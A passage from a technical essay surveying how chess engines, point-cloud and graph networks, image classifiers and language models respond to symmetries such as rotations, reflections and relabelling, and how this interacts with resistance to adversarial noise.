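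Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. Masters rarely reach pawnless positions, so Fluri and colleagues had to generate them, and Leela was much more consistent on positions from real games. The comparison is uneven, because one test takes the worst of seven transformations and the other uses only one. But rotating a random position gives another random position, so there is little reason to think that the rotated board was less familiar to Leela than the original.

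The last row comes from a genetic algorithm that searches for positions Leela evaluates inconsistently after a half turn. It starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those with the largest differences in evaluation, and alters them by moving or exchanging pieces. After up to 20 rounds, it starts again with new positions. It found differences above 0.75 nine times as often as random sampling did, but fewer small ones. In two more runs, the rates of differences above 0.75 were 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm searches for a vulnerable position rather than a harmful transformation of a given one, so it is closer to looking for the worst image in a collection than to attacking one image.

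Letting Leela search longer reduces its failures, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this most fully with a different check, in which an evaluation should stay the same after the engine's own recommended move. Searching 3,200 nodes instead of 400 reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. They did not publish the same series of measurements for board symmetries.

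### The dispute over Stockfish

Researchers disagree about what such contradictions mean in Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, ran similar tests on more than 40,000 positions and found "non-negligible deviations" for every symmetry they tried. They presented these as possible faults in the program.

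Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers. When they swapped the two sides, about 10% of the evaluations differed by more than the value of a pawn, even on the most lenient criterion. But they objected that the engine had searched only ten half-moves ahead, while the strong players they interviewed usually let it search 25 to 30. They also objected that many of the positions were random ones or puzzles that would not occur in a normal game.

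Deeper search worked on realistic positions but not on the original ones. On the original positions, searching 15 or 20 half-moves ahead slightly reduced the failures under reflections but increased those under swapped sides by about seven percentage points. Martin and colleagues collected 21,000 realistic positions from games on the website Lichess. At a depth of 20, reflecting the board almost never changed the evaluation of these positions by more than 0.3 pawns. They analysed 200 realistic positions without a depth limit, and in each one the contradictions disappeared for good beyond some depth.

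Martin and colleagues also traced the cause in the program's code. Stockfish saves time by skipping any line of play that cannot improve on what it has already found, so which lines it skips depends on the order in which it examines moves, and reflecting the board changes that order. When they altered the program to examine corresponding moves in the same order, at a depth of ten over 95% of the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on Lichess positions vanished. At a depth of 20, the change completely removed only 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% of those on Lichess positions, although about half became negligible. They concluded that the behaviour is a feature and not a bug, because forcing a symmetric order would slow the engine without making it play better.

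Fluri and colleagues and Martin and colleagues agree that the positions are equivalent, but disagree about whether a temporary contradiction is a fault. For a program that keeps searching until the contradiction disappears, Martin and colleagues have the better argument. The tests by Fluri and colleagues also suggest that search removes most of these contradictions. When Stockfish used its older, hand-written evaluation with 81,000 nodes, its evaluations of equivalent pawnless positions differed by more than 0.5 in 6.9% of cases. With far more search, the figure was 0.4%. An image classifier computes its answer once, with no such search to correct it.

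### Point clouds

Rotating a point cloud loses no points and requires no interpolation. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked four networks with isometries (transformations that preserve all distances between points, such as rotations and reflections).

Three angles describe any rotation in space. Zhao and colleagues divided the range of each angle into four, giving 64 regions, and used Thompson sampling to learn which regions fool the network most often. The method works as follows:

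1. For each region, the attacker keeps a probability distribution over its success rate. At the start, all rates are equally likely.
2. The attacker draws one number from each distribution and picks the region with the highest number. Regions with a good record usually win, but regions with few attempts sometimes do too, so the attacker continues to explore.
3. The attacker rotates the object by random angles from that region and gives it to the network.
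4. A wrong label counts as a success for the region and a correct label as a failure, and the attacker updates the region's distribution.

The attacker sees only the network's answers and uses what it learns from each object to attack the next. With at most ten attempts per object, this attack fooled the networks on 95.7% to 98.3% of the objects they had originally classified correctly in ModelNet40, a standard collection. A single attempt, which is little more than a random rotation, succeeded on 80% to 93%. So testing random rotations would have revealed most of the weakness in this case.

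Those results come from tests that allowed any rotation, including ones that turn a chair upside down. Zhao and colleagues then limited the angles for PointNet, one of the four networks, and allowed 100 attempts. They also tried a stronger attack that starts from the best rotation and uses gradients to distort the object slightly, with a penalty on the distortion.

| Largest angle about each axis | Rotation only | Rotation and distortion |
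|---|---|---|
| 90° | 99.3% | 100% |
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the last figure, a success rate above 95% with imperceptible rotations. But nearly all of that success comes from the distortion, which isn't small. Their penalty measures the largest relative change in the square of any length, and at 2.8 degrees it averaged 0.29. That corresponds to stretching the object by about 13% in one direction, or compressing it by 16%. In the worst case, the attack nearly doubled a length. Stretching is not an exact symmetry, even though a stretched chair is usually still a chair, so only the middle column is evidence about symmetries. It shows that PointNet handles rotations of a few degrees but fails badly at around 20.

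The networks clearly made these errors partly because they were trained only on objects turned about the vertical axis, so their training data rarely included anything lying on its side. Whether such errors are acceptable depends on how the network is used. Traffic cones do fall over, and a rotated cone was one of the objects that PointNet misclassified.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make rotated objects familiar to PointNet by training it on objects rotated in all directions. When they rotated 10% to 30% of the training objects, accuracy stayed near 90%, but the rotation attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Rotating every object lowered the attack's success further, but average accuracy fell to 69.5%, probably because PointNet has to learn the different orientations largely from examples.

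Reordering the points is another symmetry, but it cannot fool PointNet, because the network's design makes its output independent of their order. This holds even though training can have covered almost none of the possible orderings.

### Relabelled graphs

Graph neural networks have the same kind of protection against renumbering. In a typical one, each node repeatedly combines its own value with those of its neighbours, and the network adds up the results. If every node in the chain 1–2–3 starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own, the two ends become 2, the middle becomes 3, and the total is 7. If nodes 1 and 2 swap names, the chain reads 2–1–3 and node 1 gets the 3, but the total is still 7. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the answer, so an attacker has to alter the graph's edges or other data.

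A model that reads the graph as an ordered list has no such guarantee. Suppose it scores a graph by adding up edge weights, with a weight of 5 for an edge between nodes 1 and 3 and a weight of 1 for any other edge. The original chain then scores 2 and the renamed one scores 6. Language models also read the graph in order. They receive the chain as the text "(1, 2), (2, 3)", which becomes "(1, 2), (1, 3)" after the swap. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large enough model could learn to ignore the difference, but its design doesn't force it to.

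They tested this on 49 kinds of graph problem, with 100 graphs for each and ten random renumberings of every graph. They sorted the edges after renumbering so that a shuffled edge order would not affect the results. Renumbering changed accuracy more for language models trained specifically on graph problems than for the ordinary models they were based on.

In one task, the model had to divide a graph's nodes into two groups and match them up. In the training data, the correct groups always consisted of consecutive numbers, such as 1 to 6 and 7 to 12. The specialised models seem to have learned this shortcut, and they did worse when the nodes were numbered randomly. The renumbered graphs were unfamiliar, which explains the failure, but it still counts as a failure because the numbering has nothing to do with the problem.

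The order of the text can matter even more than the numbering. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), one language model's accuracy on the same graphs ranged from 94.0%, when the prompt listed the nodes on the relevant path first and in sequence, to 37.3%, when it listed them in reverse about three quarters of the way through. A model designed to process the graph's structure directly gave the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 combinations of graph and ordering. *GraphSOS* (2025) reports that GraphGPT, a language model trained on graph data, classified a node in a citation graph differently when the description listed the same facts in another order.

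Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, report what looks like the most dramatic failure. They showed three language models 400 pairs, each a graph and a copy with its nodes renumbered, and asked whether the two had the same structure. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 recognised between 0% and 39.2% of the pairs as having the same structure, depending on the model, the prompt and the format. Explaining in the prompt that node names are arbitrary helped GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 but not Gemini.

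This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models answered "non-isomorphic" (the structures differ) for almost every pair. That tendency also made them 91.5% to 100% accurate on pairs that did differ. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a model on two identical copies, so they cannot tell whether the renumbering caused the errors or the models tend to give that answer regardless. They also did not test the models with a reasoning mode.

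Building in the symmetry can also cause excessive invariance. Herbst and colleagues note that the most common type of graph network can fail at tasks as simple as counting cycles. For example, it cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, because every node in both has exactly two neighbours.

### Which part of the objection survives

The claim that a transformed input is not really the same input holds for some image transformations but not others. A photograph rotated by 30 degrees or shifted by a real camera has resampled or new pixels, which may cause some of the errors. AFC's errors under realistic shifts all come from these pixels. But the claim can't explain why a network changes its label when an intact picture moves one pixel across a black background, and it doesn't apply at all to a rotated chess position, a rotated point cloud or a renumbered graph.

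A better explanation is that the transformed inputs are unlike the training data, which probably accounts for much of the error on tilted photographs and objects lying on their sides. Unfamiliarity also affects how much the errors matter in practice, since a contradiction that appears only in game positions no one plays is less serious than one that appears whenever a traffic cone falls over.

However, unfamiliarity is only a partial defence of the model. Whether two inputs are equivalent depends on the task, not on how often each appears in the training data. A model with the right symmetry gives consistent answers even to inputs unlike any in its training data. The network without subsampling did this for shifted pictures, and PointNet does it for reordered points.

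## Does resisting noise conflict with respecting symmetries?

Several researchers have argued that the better a network handles rotations and shifts, the less noise it withstands, and vice versa. If so, nobody could fix both weaknesses in one model. Trained networks do often show this conflict, but the proofs of it rest on special assumptions, and much of the conflict seems to come from how networks learn.

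### Hiding the strong feature

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict is unavoidable for one kind of artificial data. Each input is a grid of numbers, or features, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, at a fixed place in the grid, is strongly informative, and the others are weakly informative. In their example with 200 weak features, the strong feature averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 200 is right about 97.7% of the time, the same as the strong feature.

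The first attacker may change every number by up to 0.28, which is enough to move the average of each weak feature from +0.14 to −0.14. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other label. The strong feature's average falls only from 1 to 0.72, and a classifier that uses only this feature is still right about 92% of the time.

The second attacker shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, which can put the strong feature in any of 7 × 7 = 49 places. Tramèr and Boneh simplify this to swapping the strong feature with the feature at any of N = 49 positions. A classifier can defeat this attacker by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the weak features elsewhere, which gives the right label about 96% of the time.

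Each attack therefore has a good defence, but the two defences use different features. The theorem states that no classifier can do well against both:

(error under noise + error under shifts) / 2 ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh estimated that the average error is at least about 42.5%, compared with 50% for always answering +1.

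The two attackers can produce almost the same inputs from opposite labels. When the first attacker adds noise to an input with label +1, the strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now point to −1. An input with label −1 already has weak features that point to −1, so the second attacker only needs to put a value near +1 in the strong position. Several of the weak features within reach usually have such a value, and the attacker swaps one of them in. The old strong value, near −1, doesn't stand out in its new place because many weak features are also near −1. Any answer a classifier gives on such inputs will be wrong for one of the two attacks.

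The proof depends on the strong feature being comparable in size to the random variation of the weak features. If it were +10 or −10, a classifier could pick whichever of the 49 values is furthest from zero and use its sign. This rule would defeat both attackers, because a swap would only move the feature and noise of 0.28 couldn't reverse its sign. The theorem thus applies to evidence that a classifier can recognise only by its position. A single dark pixel may be evidence of this kind, but a dog's face usually isn't. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

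The conflict was much milder in their experiments on real images. They trained MNIST networks against l-infinity noise of 0.3, against rotations and shifts, or against both. When the attacker could choose between the two attacks, the network trained only on noise scored 0.2%, the one trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0%, and the one trained on both scored 83.8%. That last score was at least 7.6 points lower than the specialised networks' scores when each faced only its own attack, which were 91.4% and 94.6%. On CIFAR-10 the drop was about five points.

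The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so they could resist both attacks there and failed only on new images. This suggests that the training caused much of the loss on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorised more because they hadn't found features that withstand both attacks.

They also note that rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A system could check for these pixels and pass the image to the network specialised for that attack. This system would average about 77% over the two attacks, against 73.0% for the better of the two networks trained on both. An attacker who combined noise with rotation could probably defeat it, but it shows that a better solution existed than the one training produced.

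### Black and white dots

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can make a network easier to attack. They start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If its output must stay the same under every wrap-around shift, all the weights must be equal, so it can respond only to the image's average brightness.

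Their example has two classes with one image each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Suppose grey is 0, white is 1, black is −1, and the image has 32 by 32 pixels. A linear classifier that needn't be invariant can use only the dot's pixel, and an attacker has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. The invariant classifier can use only the sign of the sum of all the pixels. For the white dot this sum is 1, and the attacker can bring it to 0 by darkening each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/1,024. The l2 size of this change is 1/32, or about 0.03.

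Singla and colleagues use results about infinitely wide networks to show that, in some simple cases, shift-invariant networks also learn linear boundaries and so have the same weakness. They report that shift invariance also makes realistic networks less robust to noise on real datasets.

But classifying the dots doesn't require a linear boundary. Consider a rule that adds the brightest and darkest pixel values and classifies the image as white if the total is positive. Shifting the image doesn't change the total. For the white dot the total is 1 + 0, and to bring it down to 0 an attacker has to darken the dot and one other pixel by 0.5 each. That change has an l2 size of 0.71, more than twenty times what the linear rule can withstand, so most of the linear rule's weakness comes from its linear boundary. Invariance still reduces robustness slightly, since the best rule without it withstands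 changes of up to 1. With invariance, a black dot may appear anywhere in the image, and one in a different place from the white dot is closer to the white-dot image than one in the same place.

### Training for one and measuring the other

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, measured the conflict in both directions on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used standard convolutional networks and, for the rotation training, also versions whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns. They measured symmetry as the share of test images that kept their predicted label after a random shift or a random rotation of up to 180 degrees, and noise resistance as the share that kept it under a PGD attack.

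They first trained networks on randomly rotated images, widening the range of angles in steps. Wider ranges made the labels more stable under rotation but less stable under noise. A standard CIFAR-10 network trained on all angles changed its label on more than half of the test images under noise of only 2/255. The equivariant networks showed the same pattern, and the average distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary shrank as invariance improved. But none of these networks had trained against noise, and such networks have almost no resistance at the usual budget of 8/255. This half of the study therefore shows that rotation training can reduce noise resistance in networks that have little to begin with.

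Kamath and colleagues then trained networks against PGD with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger budgets made the networks more resistant to noise but less stable under random rotations and shifts. This doesn't fit well with the results of Engstrom and colleagues, whose noise-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 73% of its clean accuracy under one random transformation, while their ordinary network kept 66%. The difference may be due to the larger angles that Kamath and colleagues included, or to their measure, which counts a wrong label as stable if it stays the same.

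They also trained in sequence, first on shifted images and then against noise of 8/255. The second stage removed the gain from the first. This is weak evidence that one network can't have both kinds of robustness, because the later training may have overwritten what it learned earlier. Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks at once and kept most of the resistance to each.

Kamath and colleagues also present a theorem, but it doesn't establish a conflict. In their artificial data, one feature matches the label with probability p. The weak features follow a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, which a rotation shifts without changing the first feature. If a classifier's error under noise is at most η, the theorem limits its accuracy on rotated inputs. Kamath and colleagues interpret the theorem for p close to 1/2 and η close to 0, where the limit is 50% if inputs may be rotated by 180 degrees,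 no better than guessing.

That case can't occur, because the noise in this model is strong enough to reverse all the weak features, so no classifier can have an error below 1 − p under noise, which is 50% when p is 1/2. In this model, resisting noise also protects against rotation. The same noise can turn the pattern for one orientation into the pattern for any other, so a classifier that withstands all such noise must do at least as well on rotated inputs as on noisy ones. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right with probability p under both attacks. The case for a conflict therefore depends on the experiments.

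*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* reports that training networks to resist noise makes them less resistant to some geometric changes and more resistant to others. It tested networks trained against increasingly thorough PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. As the networks became more resistant to noise, their accuracy rose steadily under flow attacks, which warp small regions, but tended to fall under rotations and shifts.

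The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of training make networks use different parts of the image. Maps of how strongly each pixel affects the output showed that noise-trained networks rely on relatively few pixels around the object's outline, while networks trained on rotations and shifts use pixels more evenly across the image. However, the rotation attack in these experiments used gradient search, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable for rotations. A grid search might have shown a different trend.

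Pareto Adversarial Training, proposed in the same paper, is meant to balance these goals. It treats clean accuracy and each kind of robustness as a separate objective and looks for the Pareto front, the set of solutions in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. It weights the losses in a way that accounts for how they interact. The front is useful to someone who has to choose a compromise, but finding it by training one kind of network doesn't prove that no network could do better.

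### Can symmetry protect against noise?

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that building symmetry into a network improves its resistance to noise. They gave small convolutional networks layers that are equivariant to quarter turns and changes of scale, and trained them without adversarial examples. Their best design runs the image through standard, rotation and scale branches in parallel and joins the results. On CIFAR-100, under PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), this network's accuracy was 29.62%, compared with 2.49% for an ordinary one.

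They also built a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns. On CIFAR-10 they compared it with a standard network that had trained against PGD:

| Budget | Equivariant network under PGD | Noise-trained network under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% | 42.1% |

If these figures are right, symmetry alone gives almost as much protection as adversarial training. That would be remarkable, because the budget of 0.03 is nearly 8/255, where strong attacks reduce ordinary networks to about 0%. But Wang and colleagues used only PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. They did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so they can't rule out that the attacks failed because the gradients were uninformative. Their noise-trained network's score of 54.0% also suggests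 a weak attack, since Mądry and colleagues measured only 45.8% for their own network at almost the same budget, although better training could explain some of the difference.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that symmetry caused the improvement. A design that applies the standard and equivariant layers one after another had almost no accuracy left under PGD at larger budgets. The three-branch network isn't equivariant as a whole, because its standard branch has no rotation symmetry. Wang and colleagues also attacked images that already had blur, fog or other corruptions, with a budget of 0.01. The three-branch network scored 2.95% on average, below the ordinary network's 7.28%, while a network with only the standard and rotation branches scored 13.59%.

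Their theorems don't show that symmetry makes a network resist noise either. The first is that in an equivariant network, the gradient has the same length at every symmetric copy of an image, provided that the transformations preserve lengths. A rotated image is then as hard to attack as the original, but both may be easy to attack. For example, the linear rule for the dots has the same gradient everywhere, yet a tiny change defeats it.

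The second theorem compares small changes that move an image along its orbit with small changes that move it off. Under quarter turns, the orbit consists of four separate images, so no small change moves an image along it and the theorem does not apply. Even for continuous rotations, the theorem shows only that the gradient varies much more off the orbit, and most adversarial noise moves an image off its orbit.

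A lack of symmetry can also help against noise, and Lindqvist's symmetry defence uses it to undo adversarial noise. Suppose an attacker has found noise that makes a network mislabel a photograph. If the network is exactly invariant to mirroring, it will give the mirror image the same wrong label, but otherwise the mirrored noise may no longer work and the correct label may return. Kamath and colleagues make the general point that an attacker can fool an invariant classifier on transformed images exactly as often as on the originals.

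This isn't a strong argument for leaving symmetry out. An attacker who knows that the system mirrors every image can compute noise for the mirrored version. A system could instead average the network's scores for the image and its mirror image, so that the attacker has to find noise that works on both. But this average stays the same when someone mirrors the input, so the whole system is invariant even though the network inside it is not.

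### Too much resistance to noise

Training against noise can also cause excessive invariance, where a model keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. A digit classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so noise of up to 0.4 changes almost none of the rounded pixels, which makes the classifier very robust to it. But an attacker can add strokes with a brightness of 0.4 to a 1 and make it look like a 4. The rounding removes the strokes, so the classifier still answers 1.

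The two kinds of error can have the same cause, but a test for only one of them misses the other. In another example, a classifier has to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 around it. The classifier ignores ten of the coordinates but is still almost 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can start on the inner sphere and increase the ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer one, and the classifier will still answer that it is on the inner sphere. Or the attacker can start on the outer sphere and move along it, making the ignored coordinates larger and the others smaller, until the answer changes even though the point is still on the outer sphere.

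In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked 40 people to label such images. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the closest match. It then made the original more like that match, either by changing a few pixels or by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. The participants saw a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

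An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of digits when it changed about 26 pixels on average. With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the changes made by hand succeeded on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the changes made by hand on 88%.

The table shows how often different networks agreed with people on images whose label had changed. All the networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

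| Network | A few pixels changed | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against l-infinity noise of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against l2 noise of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The percentages come from small numbers of images, but every robust network agreed with people less than the ordinary network did, even those trained with budgets below 0.1. Networks trained against larger budgets agreed with people less. Agreement is often lower for changes of 0.3 than for changes of 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's answer.

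Certificates don't prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has changed which digit people see.

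As with the shifted square, enlarging the ball can't replace treating symmetry separately. A ball with a budget of 0.4 includes images of other digits but usually excludes the original digit shifted by one pixel. Choosing a better distance doesn't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since one could use that distance to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The action-induced distance brings symmetric copies together, but two people's handwritten 4s may still be far apart.

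Ordinary test scores don't reveal excessive invariance because the test images are too uniform. MNIST digits are centred, upright and clean, so a network can rely on features that would be poor evidence elsewhere. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and noise of 0.4 barely affects it.

Training on true symmetries reduces this problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits with small rotations and shifts as well as noise, robustness to large noise became harder to achieve. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained on noise alone, though still less often than the ordinary network. The conflict between noise and symmetry was partly beneficial in this experiment, because the resistance to noise that the networks lost was excessive.

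### When the task forces a conflict

Suppose the symmetries never change the correct label, and all inputs in each noise ball tested share one correct label. The rule that always gives the correct label then passes both the noise test and the symmetry test, so any conflict between the two must come from the network or its training.

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data doesn't meet these conditions. Every input can occur with either label, so no rule is always correct, and the attackers can make inputs with opposite labels nearly identical. The task itself causes that conflict. In the dots example, the linear boundary causes the conflict, because the dots do meet the conditions for noise with an l2 size below 0.71, and the rule based on the brightest and darkest pixels handles both shifts and noise.

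MNIST with a budget of 0.3 doesn't meet them either. People could see a different digit within the ball for about a quarter of the images altered by hand, so a classifier that agreed with people could give the same label throughout the ball for at most about three quarters of digits. Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained network scored 91.4%, so some of its robustness was probably excessive. Adding rotations and shifts lowered the score by 7.6 points, and part of that drop may therefore not be a real loss.

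For CIFAR-10, the usual noise budgets are probably small enough to avoid this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that noise of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about these images, but the standard budget is 8/255, about a third of that, and Tramèr and Boneh used only 4/255. Small rotations and shifts also rarely change what a photograph shows. A classifier that handles both noise and these transformations should therefore exist for most of these images, and the five points lost on CIFAR-10 are more likely due to the networks and their training than to the task itself.

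## Do more capable models make fewer of these errors?

On CIFAR-10, most of the difficulty of resisting both noise and rotation seemed to come from how networks learn, so better training might remove most of it. A model trained on billions of pages and pictures has seen similar objects at many angles and similar lists in many orders, and it may have learned that angle and order don't matter. Herbst and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for language models that read graphs.

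One reason to expect otherwise is that the training data is uneven. Nearly all photographs are upright, and nearly all written chess positions follow one layout. More data of the same kind improves a model on the usual form but adds few examples of the others. For instance, OpenCLIP's huge training set did not make it stable under one-pixel shifts.

### Chess positions as text

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu and colleagues gave chess positions to six language models in late 2025 and asked for evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, from White's side. They used 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. Two evaluations counted as consistent if they differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. A colour swap should reverse the sign of the evaluation, and the comparison allowed for this.

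The models receive each position as a line of text that lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. A fourth test kept the position unchanged but replaced this line with an English description. The table shows the share of all 500 pairs that each model evaluated consistently. The first column gives each model's average disagreement with Stockfish, in centipawns.

| Model | Error against Stockfish | Half turn | Mirroring | Colour swap | English description |
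|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |

In the last three columns, the four most accurate models are also the four most consistent, which favours the first expectation. However, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs, and the least accurate model was the most consistent on them.

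Even where accuracy and consistency are correlated, an accurate evaluation of one form of a position doesn't guarantee a consistent evaluation of the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated one position at −450, close to Stockfish's −447. After the colour swap it gave −450 again, while Stockfish gave +425. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which are consistent but underestimate the advantage both times.

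Averaging the gaps between paired evaluations would have hidden most of the rotation failures, because the average leaves out every pair without two centipawn scores. In 274 rotated pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluated both positions but claimed a forced mate in at least one. In another 178, it left at least one position without an evaluation. Its mean gap of 627 centipawns therefore covers only the remaining 48 pairs. GPT-5.1 gave two centipawn scores for 366 pairs, and its mean gap was 2,531. By this measure Claude looks four times as stable as GPT-5.1, although each was consistent on only about 3% of all the rotated pairs.

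Together, the six models refused to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, the model described the legal position as illegal or impossible, most often because one side supposedly had more than one king. The models therefore seem to have misread the board before they evaluated it. A half turn reverses the whole description of the board, so White's pieces tend to come first, while mirroring reverses only the order within each row. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on the usual pattern of the text than on the geometry of the board.

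Not all of these gaps are failures of symmetry. The rotated positions came from random play with the pawns removed, and the models evaluated them poorly even before rotation. GPT-5.1 was off by 620 centipawns on average, and two estimates that far from the truth will often disagree by more than 300. In 223 of the rotated pairs and 349 of the mirrored ones, the original position also had castling rights that the transformed one lacked. Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions in each of these pairs differed by up to 80 centipawns, which is too little to explain most gaps of more than 300.

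Each model also evaluated each input only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. Leela's evaluations were more consistent when it searched longer, and reasoning might help language models in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that did reason, was among the least consistent. However, 144 of its requests reached the token limit without producing an answer, and it differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. Testing whether reasoning helps would require running the same model with and without it.

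### Flipped and rotated pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on pictures altered in 49 ways. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters. A vertical flip, which exchanges top and bottom, lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on MMBench, where most questions depend on the picture, and by 4.2 points on MMMU-Pro, where models can answer more of the questions from general knowledge. On MMBench, the flip did more harm than 39 of 42 other alterations at their highest setting, including heavy noise, fog and compression.

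The answers changed more often than these drops in accuracy suggest. On MMMU-Pro, the flip turned 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 4.2 points, although about one answer in eight switched.

However, flipping a picture vertically can change the correct answer to a question about it, such as whether a lamp is above a table. Saxena and colleagues scored every answer against the original key, so they counted some correct answers as errors and may also have given credit for answers that ignored the flip. The flip also turns any text in the picture into upside-down mirror writing, which people find hard to read too.

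Larger models did somewhat better on altered pictures, but this seems to be mainly because they did better on all pictures. In the Qwen family, the 30-billion-parameter model made about 20% fewer errors than the 4-billion one on unaltered MMBench pictures. On a group of seven simple changes that includes vertical and horizontal flips, it made only about 14% fewer. In the InternVL family, the 14-billion model did worse on that group than the 8-billion one. The vertical flip alone turned between about 10% and 16% of MMBench answers from right to wrong, depending on the model.

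Two other benchmarks test whether models understand rotation, rather than whether their answers stay the same when an image is rotated. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On 50 photographs, GPT-5 was right about all the upright ones and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% and 59% on the two quarter turns. People scored at least 97% at every angle. GPT-5 averaged 70% across the four angles, only slightly better than the older GPT-4o's 65%.

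A model can score low here and still label objects correctly in the rotated photograph. A model whose output was invariant to rotation would name the same angle for all four versions and so score 25%.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RotOutBench, which tests whether a model can predict what a picture would show after a half turn. For example, 16 would read 91. Seven of the nine small open models tested could read at least 89% of such strings when shown either version. But the best model predicted only 6.14% of the rotated strings from the originals, and most predicted 2% or fewer. The rotated strings are themselves ordinary text, so reading them doesn't require tolerance of rotation, and the benchmark doesn't measure consistency under rotation. The results suggest, though, that these models would struggle to handle an unfamiliar orientation by working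 out how the picture would look the other way up.

### Reordered answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a cleaner test than flipping a picture, because it loses no information. The correct option stays the same unless its wording refers to the others, as in "all of the above".

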